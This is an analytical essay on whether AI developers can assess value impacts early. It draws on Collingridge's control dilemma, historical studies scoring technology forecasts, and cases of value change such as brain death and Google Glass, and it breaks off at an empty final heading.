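# Can AI developers assess value impacts before new capabilities become entrenched?

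## The control dilemma and what an early assessment must achieve

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, carried out to inform decisions about it. Joe Coates gave the field its first formal definition in 1976, according to *Technology Assessment*, a short history from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). Coates emphasised consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". In 1971, he used television as an example, tracing a chain of effects in which people went to local clubs less and saw less of their neighbours, then became isolated. Couples came to rely too heavily on each other for company, and divorce rates rose. It is hard to say whether television did all this, because cause and effect in such matters are difficult to establish even in hindsight.

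The chain is still a good example of a value impact. A value impact is an effect of a technology on what people value, on how well a value such as privacy or autonomy fares, or on what people take a value to mean. In Coates's story, the effect was a change in how much husbands and wives expected of each other.

Assessors try to give early warning while the makers of a technology can still change their plans. They have never aimed to predict exact effects and dates. IAIA gives the example of the appliance company Whirlpool, which launched a household trash compactor in the 1970s without fully assessing its environmental and social effects. Whirlpool withdrew it after hostile press coverage and local bans. The mistake hurt the company, but households could stop using the compactor without changing much else.

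A technology is entrenched when other technologies, habits, firms or people depend on it, so that changing it is expensive. The car is one example. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), attributes the car's lock-in to mass adoption and to the roads, car parks and repair facilities that grew up around it. Social norms and the car industry shaped each other, with results that ranged from greater freedom and rural living to congestion and sedentary habits. The question is whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can learn about value impacts before this kind of dependence sets in.

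### The motor car in 1908

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is the classic reason to doubt that developers can assess impacts early enough. Early in a technology's life, people could control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

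Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments and makers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality, the supply of non-renewable resources or social life, or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are clear, but the car is very hard to change. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy keeps Collingridge's names for the two halves of the dilemma. The prediction horn is the attempt to control a technology by forecasting its consequences, which fails because the forecasts are unreliable. The control horn is the attempt to react to consequences as they appear, which fails because the technology has become rigid.

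The parliamentary record of the time partly supports Collingridge. People were assessing the motor car and had worked out some of its effects. In July 1906, a member of parliament asked about the danger to health and damage to property from the dust that cars threw up, and the minister, John Burns, replied that he had passed such complaints to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars (Hansard 1906). In 1908, the year Collingridge chose, members could still discuss limiting the speed cars were capable of as a practical measure (Hansard 1908). One wanted the government to warn manufacturers that it would stop registering cars able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, asked about banning from the public highway any vehicle that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground.

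But they discussed dust, speed and worn road surfaces, which anyone could see from the roadside. The Royal Commission took the same matters seriously. According to *Royal conclusions*, a look back in the trade publication Commercial Motor, it recommended a limit of twelve miles an hour in towns, villages and other places that called for caution, and concluded that a well-built road gives off far less dust than a poor one. Better roads were a sensible answer to dust, but roads are also the first item on ACOLA's list of what locked the car in. Treating the visible effect this way thus favoured the infrastructure that would make the unseen effects hard to undo.

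Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010), find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge, and who holds power. Each can fail in a particular case, so the dilemma is better treated as a risk to check for than as a law. They also note that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

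Those proposals take up much of Collingridge's work, but most people who cite him leave them out. Genus and Stirling document the omission in writing on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that tries to bring ethics and public views into projects early. Writers in this movement usually quote the dilemma and then argue for more foresight and earlier public engagement, although Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless.

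Collingridge based this view on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by exposing errors in their theories and never by proving them. He concluded that nobody can fully justify a decision about technology in advance. Under Bayesian decision theory, which he opposed, a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a probability and picks the option with the highest expected gain. Collingridge argued that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a new technology. Since people must therefore decide under ignorance and will make mistakes, he thought they should prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct.

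He called such decisions corrigible. (In AI safety the same word describes an AI system that accepts correction; here it describes only decisions about technology.) On the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake imposes only small costs, and when they can remove those costs quickly and at little expense. A rough formula puts the parts together:

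cost of a mistake = harm per month × (months to detect + months to correct) + cost of the remedy

Suppose a messaging company adds a notice that tells senders when the recipient has opened their message, and some users start to feel that they owe everyone an instant reply. Suppose also that this pressure does 10 cents of harm per user per month.

| Invented figures | Low adoption | Wide adoption |
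|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harm per month | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Months to detect | 6 | 2 |
| Months to correct | 1 | 12 |
| Cost of the remedy | $5,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Cost of the mistake | $1,000 × 7 + $5,000 = $12,000 | $1,000,000 × 14 + $20,000,000 = $34,000,000 |

When adoption is wide, complaints pile up and the mistake is detected faster, but correcting it takes longer because employers, rival apps and users' habits have come to depend on the notice. With a thousand times as many users, the mistake costs about 2,800 times as much. The number of users accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from a slower and more expensive remedy, partly offset by faster detection. This calculation assumes that users still find the pressure unwelcome, but some technologies change the standards by which people judge them.

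Genus and Stirling describe several obstacles to correction that Collingridge identified, each of which raises some term in the formula. Entrenchment makes the remedy slower and more expensive, because changing one technology means changing the others that depend on it. Competition between firms, countries or regional blocs eventually leads every rival to improve the same design, so nobody develops the alternative that a correction would need.

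The hedging circle, which Collingridge took from energy planning, delays the detection of mistakes. Planners fear a shortage, so they assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right. Planners count only shortages as errors, so overbuilding never shows up as a mistake.

Dogmatic experts delay detection too. In Collingridge's view, experts tend to be optimistic and narrowly technical, and they serve the large organisations that commission their work. When one expert dominates a field, few people are in a position to catch that expert's errors. Genus and Stirling mention what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

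The last obstacle is scale, which Collingridge measured by long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied it in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap per unit of output once they run, but they are slow and expensive to change if the decision to build them was wrong.

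His practical advice follows from the list. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Where the cost of a remedy is unknown, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice was wrong. He also advised continuing to scrutinise a technology after it has become entrenched. Following this advice is expensive, as Collingridge acknowledged, because flexibility usually means giving up economies of scale.

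### How much prediction correction needs

Croy's objection is about cost. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on air quality, then nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or what the pollution would cost while it lasted. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so it has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility, and for that it needs some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be. Mistakes will happen, but they may be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible path.

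He is just as sceptical about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is always practically infinite. People want to keep the desirable ones, and they have to predict to tell which those are.

Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. That seems right for ranking options. One can see without forecasting energy demand that a power station that takes ten years to build is harder to revise than a rooftop panel. But a developer cannot use that ranking to decide how much extra to pay for the more flexible option, so Croy's objection still holds on that point.

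The messaging example shows both the objection and its limits. Suppose closer monitoring of the first 10,000 users would cost $50,000 and cut detection time from six months to two. During the small trial, that would save only $4,000. The monitoring is worthwhile only if it might also prevent the $34 million mistake later, so the company has to estimate how likely that is. A very rough estimate will do, because with these invented figures the monitoring pays for itself if the chance is above about 1 in 740.

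Croy's repair is similar. Many technologies, perhaps most, fall between total ignorance of their consequences and knowledge that arrives too late. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Under complete ignorance, there is no reason to favour any path, even a corrigible one. With a little knowledge, it makes sense to develop a variety of options, and as predictions begin to succeed, the case for particular paths gets stronger. Croy therefore drops the demand that every technology be corrigible and asks only that some of the options under development always be so. How well people can predict consequences in a given field is an empirical question, which one can check against past forecasts.

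### Risks that societies managed well and badly

Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed the decades since in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from about 2016. He distinguishes knowledge conditions, which are met when people know enough about a risk to choose a response, from control conditions, which are met when they have the legal, political and managerial means to carry it out. The two often conflict, but Parson finds that societies have handled three types of risk fairly well.

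One consists of new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", he writes. A new factory process may be poorly understood, but the pollutants leaving its chimney are not new, and regulators already have instruments for them. Control usually came late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up.

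Complex systems with rare and terrible failures, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, are another type. Knowledge is weaker because nobody can calculate every path to a disaster and few operators ever experience one. Control is strong because engineers can build in several layers of protection, a fairly small number of competent organisations run the facilities, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. Parson cites projections of no public deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island and about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, though estimates for Chernobyl vary widely. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States were killing an estimated 13,200 people a year in 2010. Parson does not count nuclear waste or the diversion of material for weapons as solved problems.

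The remaining type that went well is catastrophic risk from scientific research itself, as in early experiments with recombinant DNA, work that made dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and high-energy particle colliders. Experts disagreed about whether these risks were real, but public funders could attach conditions or halt the work, and the researchers formed small, closely connected groups. Parson acknowledges that these cases may not count as successes. If experts understood the risks too poorly, the assessments may have been a ritual and the good outcomes may have been luck.

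Three other types have gone badly. In the first, scientists discover that products already in wide use cause harm in a previously unknown way. Examples are smog from car exhaust, which Haagen-Smit identified in Los Angeles in the 1950s, and the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. Honest scientific doubt about the new claim mixes with lobbying by firms whose products it threatens, and regulators may need powers they do not yet have.

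Other risks depend mostly on how people respond to a technology. Parson's examples include the effect of smartphones on adolescents' social and sexual behaviour, and genetic enhancement of children, which might set off an arms race between parents or undermine ideas of autonomy and shared humanity. These risks are hard to predict because they depend on choices that people have not yet made. They are also hard to control because the same device can do good or harm depending on how people use it. Rules on the device may fail to prevent the harmful uses, while rules on its use are hard to enforce and raise concerns about personal liberty.

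The last type is technology without clear boundaries, where one name covers many different activities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this group, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and several others. Debating these activities under one name obscures differences between their actual risks. Rules written for the whole category cover too much or too little, or become ineffective as developers make small changes.

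AI arguably also belongs to the type that depends on how people respond, which Parson expects to matter most when an innovation creates a general capability with many possible uses. Value impacts make the problem harder. Parson wrote mainly about environmental, health and safety risks, and every success he lists involves a physical harm. The examples closest to value impacts, smartphones and genetically enhanced children, are all among the failures.

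A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have more control than Parson's category would suggest, because it can alter or withdraw the model for everybody at once. No carmaker could do that with cars already sold. However, this control does not extend to the habits that users have built around the model.

For the hard kinds of risk, Parson recommends assessment that is more exploratory than normal science, in which people ask how others might want to use a capability and try to put bounds on what could happen. He also recommends that governments intervene earlier, with controls they can tighten or loosen as they learn. He admits that this shifts authority from elected bodies towards technical ones. Genus and Stirling find a related gap in Collingridge, who wanted the people affected by a technology to share power over it but never explained how to identify them or make sure they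 had any influence.

### Four questions for each case

An early assessment can therefore succeed without an accurate forecast. It has to identify a possible effect clearly enough for someone to watch for it, and reach people who can act while changes are still easy to make. There are four questions for judging whether an assessment did both, and they apply equally to a government office, a research moratorium and the release of an AI model. The first example is the motor car.

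1. **Was the effect foreseen?** A general unease about the technology is not enough; someone must have named the effect. British politicians had named dust and speed by 1908. Nobody had explained smog.
2. **How long before wide use did the warning come?** This interval is the lead time. For smog it was negative, since the cars were already on the road when Haagen-Smit identified the mechanism.
3. **Who had the power to act?** In 1908 Parliament could have capped the speed of every new car in Britain. The people who breathed the dust could only send in complaints.
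4. **What changed as a result?** Parson observes that formal assessments have often degraded into procedural requirements, so a published report does not count as a change. A different design, a delayed or cancelled release, or a new rule does.

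## How accurate forecasts of technology and its effects have been

Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless. Croy replied that how well people predict is an empirical question, and several researchers have scored old forecasts. Their headline results range from 14% to 76% correct, and much of that spread comes from differences in scoring rules. Most of the forecasts are also about the arrival of machines, with little about their effects on people's lives.

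### Forecasts of new capabilities

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that came true to "What?" for a baffling one. About 45% of the items had an average rating of "Okay", the second-highest grade, or better. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation.

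Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that one can conclude much from the 45%. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), he explains that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no way to tell how many of the successes were obvious at the time. Some items were also so vague ("New techniques for keeping physically fit") that a generous judge could count them as successes on thin evidence, and an item could arrive at any time before 2000 and still count. Even with these lenient criteria, Kahn and Wiener look badly overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list.

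Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to roughly 300 forecasts. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. Of the nine features they tested, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the timing better.

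The selection of forecasts may have raised these scores, because the researchers could mark only those that were specific enough to check and for which they found evidence. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts in a larger 2012 follow-up extracted 2,279 forecasts, found 2,092 specific enough, and verified 1,055. Failures may be more common among the forecasts they could not verify, because it is easier to document that a machine appeared than that it never did.

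The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including one novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if someone anywhere in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally.

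That standard is easy to meet because it does not require the technology to be widely adopted. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention, an omission they acknowledge as a serious limitation. The judges worked for an army that uses such forecasts to plan research. However, they gave their marks about two years before the 2020 deadline, so they may have marked some forecasts wrong that came true by the deadline.

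Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 expected a machine by 2020 and it appeared in 2005. The forecast is a complete success under the Army rule but fails under the dated rule, which required the machine to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Early arrival may be welcome to someone who buys weapons, but a forecast date fifteen years too late is a serious error for someone who wants to assess a technology before people depend on it.

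| Study | Forecasts marked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, mostly from the 1990s, for 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average of 0.76 |
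| Mullins (2018) | 435, made ten or more years ahead | Event close to the predicted year | 37% for technology, 18% for the economy |

The last row is a follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which Muehlhauser commissioned from Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. It found no drop in accuracy at longer range. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36% of the time and ten-year forecasts 34%, which casts some doubt on the earlier figure of 14%. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, still complains that the forecasters in such studies rarely said how confident they were, and that there is usually no simple rival method to compare them with.

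Forecasts about computing and information did better than others in both Albright's and Fye's studies, and Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for information technologies against 0.65 for physical ones. Albright attributes this to steady gains in performance and falling costs that were already visible in 1967. Collingridge's pessimism therefore seems too strong for capabilities that follow a measurable trend.

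### Forecasts of effects

Kott and Perconti scored technical readiness because judging impact or adoption is harder and less objective. That is sensible for planning research, but a technology's effect on values depends on its impact and adoption, which they left out.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, provides the most direct comparison, checking Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

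The historian Jill Lepore came to a similar view after reading a set of forecasts from 1968. Most of the expected machines now exist, she wrote, but most have had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). This is her impression from reading the forecasts, which she did not score. One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly expected people to send pictures and text and to operate distant computers on almost the scale of the telephone, but wrote that he could not guess what all this would "do to the world."

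Lepore counted the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool among the more prescient contributors. Pool's later book, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), is a retrospective technology assessment that, as Friedel describes it, compares the telephone's forecast effects on society with what happened. Pool found that the best forecasters, such as Alexander Graham Bell and the telephone executive Theodore Vail, combined technical knowledge with market analysis. They were also in a position to build the network they had predicted, so their record reflects their control over the outcome as well as their foresight.

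Pool also found that the telephone could have opposite effects on cities. It made skyscrapers practical, since offices on high floors no longer needed a stream of messengers, but it also helped firms and families move to the suburbs. Forecasters who predicted denser cities and those who predicted more scattered ones could both point to evidence. Pool's comparison depends on judging what the telephone caused, which is much harder than judging whether a machine exists.

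Forecasts of effects should be easier when the project is local and the harm is physical. US federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before major projects that may significantly affect the environment, and auditors can later visit the site. *The precision and accuracy of U.S. environmental impact statements* (Culhane, 1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements against outcomes. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third came close to the outcome without some qualification. Imprecise wording makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. An agency that predicts "some" extra noise from a road is almost certain to be right, but local residents learn very little from the forecast.

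British researchers have tested early warnings more rigorously. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) explains that health services want notice of new treatments so that they can plan budgets, buildings and staff. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre supplied such notice. In 2004 Sue Simpson and colleagues evaluated its predictions as if they were a medical test, comparing them with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

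The centre flagged 71% of the technologies that went on to have a large impact (its sensitivity) and correctly left 73% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Most of its flags were still wrong, because large impacts are rare. If 60 of 1,000 new technologies were to have a large impact, the centre would flag about 43 of those 60, along with about 254 of the other 940. Only about one flag in seven would be correct, which matches the 14% that Simpson and colleagues found. Of the technologies left unflagged, 98% did not go on to have a large impact. There were so few high-impact cases that the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 92%.

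Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that if the health service restricts a treatment because of a warning, the treatment has little impact and the test counts the warning as a false alarm. Any score based only on whether the predicted effect occurred will penalise an assessment that helped prevent that effect.

### From capability to value impact

A forecast of a value impact assumes that a capability will arrive, that people will adopt it, that a social effect will follow, and that the effect will matter morally. A forecaster can be right about the capability and wrong about any of the others.

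People often don't adopt the technologies that forecasters predict. Kay (1998), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, reviewed predictions from Kahn and Wiener's institute and noted that automated grocery and department stores had become feasible, but people did not want them. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, compared the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked with their later sales. Only four had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies that the magazine had not picked passed that mark, three of them with more than $100 billion. Funk counted the successful technologies that forecasters missed, which the Army study left out, and the forecasters did much worse than in that study. Sales are an imperfect measure of adoption, though, since a cheap or free product can change habits without earning much.

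Forecasts of social effects are hard to score partly because people word them loosely. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu strictly re-scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of those by Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, too vague to score.

For the moral link, researchers can at least score forecasts of changes in opinion. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* describes a forecast covering 102 moral issues, with a preregistered scoring method and a benchmark forecast to beat. But a survey shows only whether people approve of something, not whether a change in their relationships or expectations is a loss.

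Someone in 2018 might have predicted that software would learn to write convincing personal messages, and that people would therefore come to doubt the sincerity of condolences and apologies. The probabilities for this chain are invented, and each assumes that the previous step happened.

| Link | Invented probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Software can write a convincing personal message | 0.9 | 90% |
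| Many people use it for condolences and apologies | 0.6 | 54% |
| Recipients begin to doubt that the sender meant the words | 0.4 | 22% |
| The doubt is a morally important loss | 0.5 | 11% |

The forecaster is 90% sure of the capability but should be only 11% sure of the value impact. Better technical forecasting would hardly help, since certainty about the capability would raise the 11% only to 12%. Learning that people do use the software this way would raise it to 20%, and seeing recipients become suspicious would raise it to 50%. The most useful evidence therefore arrives after adoption has begun, as Collingridge would have expected. Small errors in the four probabilities also compound. If each is 0.1 too high, the true figure is about 5%, and if each is 0.1 too low, it is 21%.

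However, a developer can consider more than one effect. Suppose it lists twenty possible uses of the same capability, each with these probabilities, and suppose that the uses are independent once the capability exists. The chance that at least one leads to a morally important loss is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.88²⁰), or about 83%. On average, about two of the twenty would lead to such a loss. Most entries would be wrong as predictions, but the developer could still use the list to decide what to measure during a small release. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the developer can check each entry, and it would still not be watching for effects that nobody listed.

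### Scored forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have not scored well, even though AI is an information technology with many measurable trends and so should be among the easier things to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests).

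Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Four questions are a small sample, and the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models may explain all four errors.

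Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate technology and weapons, individual participants did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. The questions favoured such rules because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Participants erred in the opposite direction on green technology, greatly overestimating how much carbon dioxide direct air capture would remove in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Capturing carbon at scale requires plants and investment, so this forecast resembles a forecast of adoption more than a forecast of benchmark scores does.

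When capabilities arrive sooner than expected, even a correct warning about their effects leaves less time to prepare. Newer forecasts leave the pace of progress very uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts on their panel disagreed widely and that each was also unsure of their own forecasts. The vast majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

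Few forecasts of AI's adoption have been scored. The roboticist Brooks has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, including some about the deployment of self-driving cars, but he is one forecaster judging himself. No comparable set of scored forecasts exists for AI's effects on how people live and what they value. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. They include labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services, but neither would measure a change in what people expect from one another.

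## Technologies that changed the values used to judge them

Value impacts are harder to assess than injuries because a technology can change the standard by which people judge it. A broken leg counted as an injury before cars arrived and still does, so anyone can compare the number of broken legs before and after. An assessor of value impacts who relies on today's standard may warn against something that users will later welcome, or approve something that they will later regret.

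### Death and the mechanical ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors generally declared death when a patient's breathing and heartbeat had stopped. When either failed, the other soon failed too, and so did the brain. During the Copenhagen polio epidemic of 1952, medical students kept paralysed patients alive by squeezing air into their lungs by hand, and hospitals soon had ventilators to do this. Some patients on ventilators had permanently lost all brain function, but their hearts kept beating because the machines supplied oxygen.

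Nobody had needed to decide before whether a person in that state was alive. Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII, who replied in 1957 that it was up to doctors to determine the moment of death. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response to painful stimuli, no reflexes, and no breathing during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat brain-wave recording confirmed the finding. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can mimic the condition.

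If a hospital switched off the ventilators of ten such patients, ten people would die afterwards by the 1952 standard, but none would by the committee's standard, because all ten were already dead. An assessor counting the deaths would first have to choose a standard, and the ventilator was the reason there were two.

The committee gave two reasons for the change. Keeping these patients on ventilators burdened families, hospitals and people waiting for beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier. The committee's reasons show that a new standard would be useful, not that a person whose brain has stopped working is dead. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) cites this case as an example of a technology changing how doctors and patients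 think about the ethics of ending life. Most US states later wrote brain criteria into law, though New Jersey made an exception for patients whose religious beliefs reject them.

Ventilators were already in use when Pope Pius XII answered anaesthetists' questions about them in 1957. The Harvard committee on brain death reported in 1968, sixteen years after the Copenhagen polio epidemic had spurred the use of mechanical ventilation. Its members were mostly doctors, joined by a lawyer, a theologian and a historian. They proposed a new rule for declaring death and left the ventilator unchanged, which seems reasonable because ventilators were also saving other patients.

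### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

The argument about values began much earlier in the life of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera. Google began selling Glass to selected testers in 2013 for $1,500. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) explains that Google treated privacy as control over information and promised wearers control of their own data. This did not protect the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming.

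In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined how people described the value of privacy in online discussions of Glass, and which new meanings emerged. They call this studying "morality in the making". People worried about wearers in gym locker rooms, in cinemas and on dates. Some called Glass the end of privacy, but went on to describe what they wanted to keep. The concerns included civil inattention (the courtesy by which strangers in public notice one another and then look away), the freedom to build an identity without a permanent record, and the blurring of the line between remembering and forgetting.

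These findings show what the gadget could mean to people, but they cannot show how common each meaning was, because people who argue about a gadget online are not a representative sample. Many of them had probably never met anyone wearing it. But they were reacting to a real product with known features, so they had to guess much less than someone asked in 2003 about wearable cameras in general.

Kudina and Verbeek use the Google Glass case to add a moral version of the control dilemma. By the time people know a technology's effects, it may have changed the values they would have used to judge it at the start. They propose studying people when they first encounter a technology, which they describe as a modest form of anticipation. People first encountered Glass while Google could still change course. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015, but it is hard to say how much privacy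 concerns contributed, because the device was also expensive and unfinished.

### How a new problem changes a value

Van de Poel and Kudina explain such changes with ideas from John Dewey, the American pragmatist philosopher. They treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent. A change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. They first try the values they already have. If those values do not help, people reinterpret them or develop new ones, then act on the result to see whether the trouble goes away.

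Van de Poel and Kudina describe three possible outcomes. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation only. In their example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread. Jane wants all of them, remembers that she ought to share, and concludes that she may take three because she is much hungrier. If many people reason this way in many situations, the general idea of justice may shift from equal shares towards shares according to need, which is called value adaptation. In value emergence, which is rarer, people find no existing value that helps and form a new one.

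Glass is mainly a case of dynamism, and becomes adaptation to the extent that the new meanings of privacy spread to other technologies. Van de Poel and Kudina's example of adaptation is the right to be forgotten, which the European Union's highest court recognised in 2014 after years of trouble over old photographs and convictions that stayed searchable indefinitely. They admit that this classification is debatable, since a British law of 1974 already let people avoid disclosing some old convictions. Their example of emergence is sustainability. The ventilator also fits the scheme, most naturally as adaptation, because doctors could not usefully apply the old criterion and revised it.

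On this account, a technology changes values indirectly, by creating a problem that people can respond to in several ways. That makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to anticipate both the problem and the response. Someone in 1952 might have worked out that ventilators would keep hearts beating in patients without brain function. It would have been much harder to guess that doctors would respond by redefining death, rather than keeping the old definition and agreeing on rules for switching the ventilator off.

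### Why institutions act on hard impacts

Institutions have had little practice with such problems. Swierstra (2015) explains why in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*. Policymakers and technology companies treat an impact as hard if it can be quantified, nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, and the technology directly causes it. A boiler explosion meets all three criteria. Impacts that fail any of these criteria are soft. For example, social media may cheapen friendship, but friendship can't be readily quantified, people disagree about whether online friendship is worse or merely different, and users contribute to the effect through how they use the product.

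The tests also determine who is held responsible. When a harm is measured, agreed on and directly caused, an official can include it in a cost-benefit analysis and a court can order a company to pay for it. Liberal states have another reason to prefer hard impacts, because they try to prevent harm without telling citizens how to live. Soft impacts therefore become what Swierstra calls "orphan impacts", for which nobody is clearly accountable.

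He does not endorse the distinction, which he sees as largely a rhetorical one that powerful groups use to decide what they will answer for. It is also a matter of degree. People may be able to measure how far a genetically modified plant spreads without agreeing that the spread is bad. They may agree that playing violent computer games all day is harmful but disagree about how much to blame the player. The distinction also shifts over time. Engineers once had to take seriously the charge that a product was "unnatural" but could ignore sustainability, and today the reverse is true.

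Swierstra expects soft impacts to become more prominent for two reasons. People in rich countries now spend less effort on food and safety and more on friendship, recognition and self-development, where harm is harder to define. Technologies have also moved from the factory into bodies, homes and relationships. He offers no measurements for these hypotheses, but the move into private life, at least, is easy to see.

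### Methods for anticipating moral change

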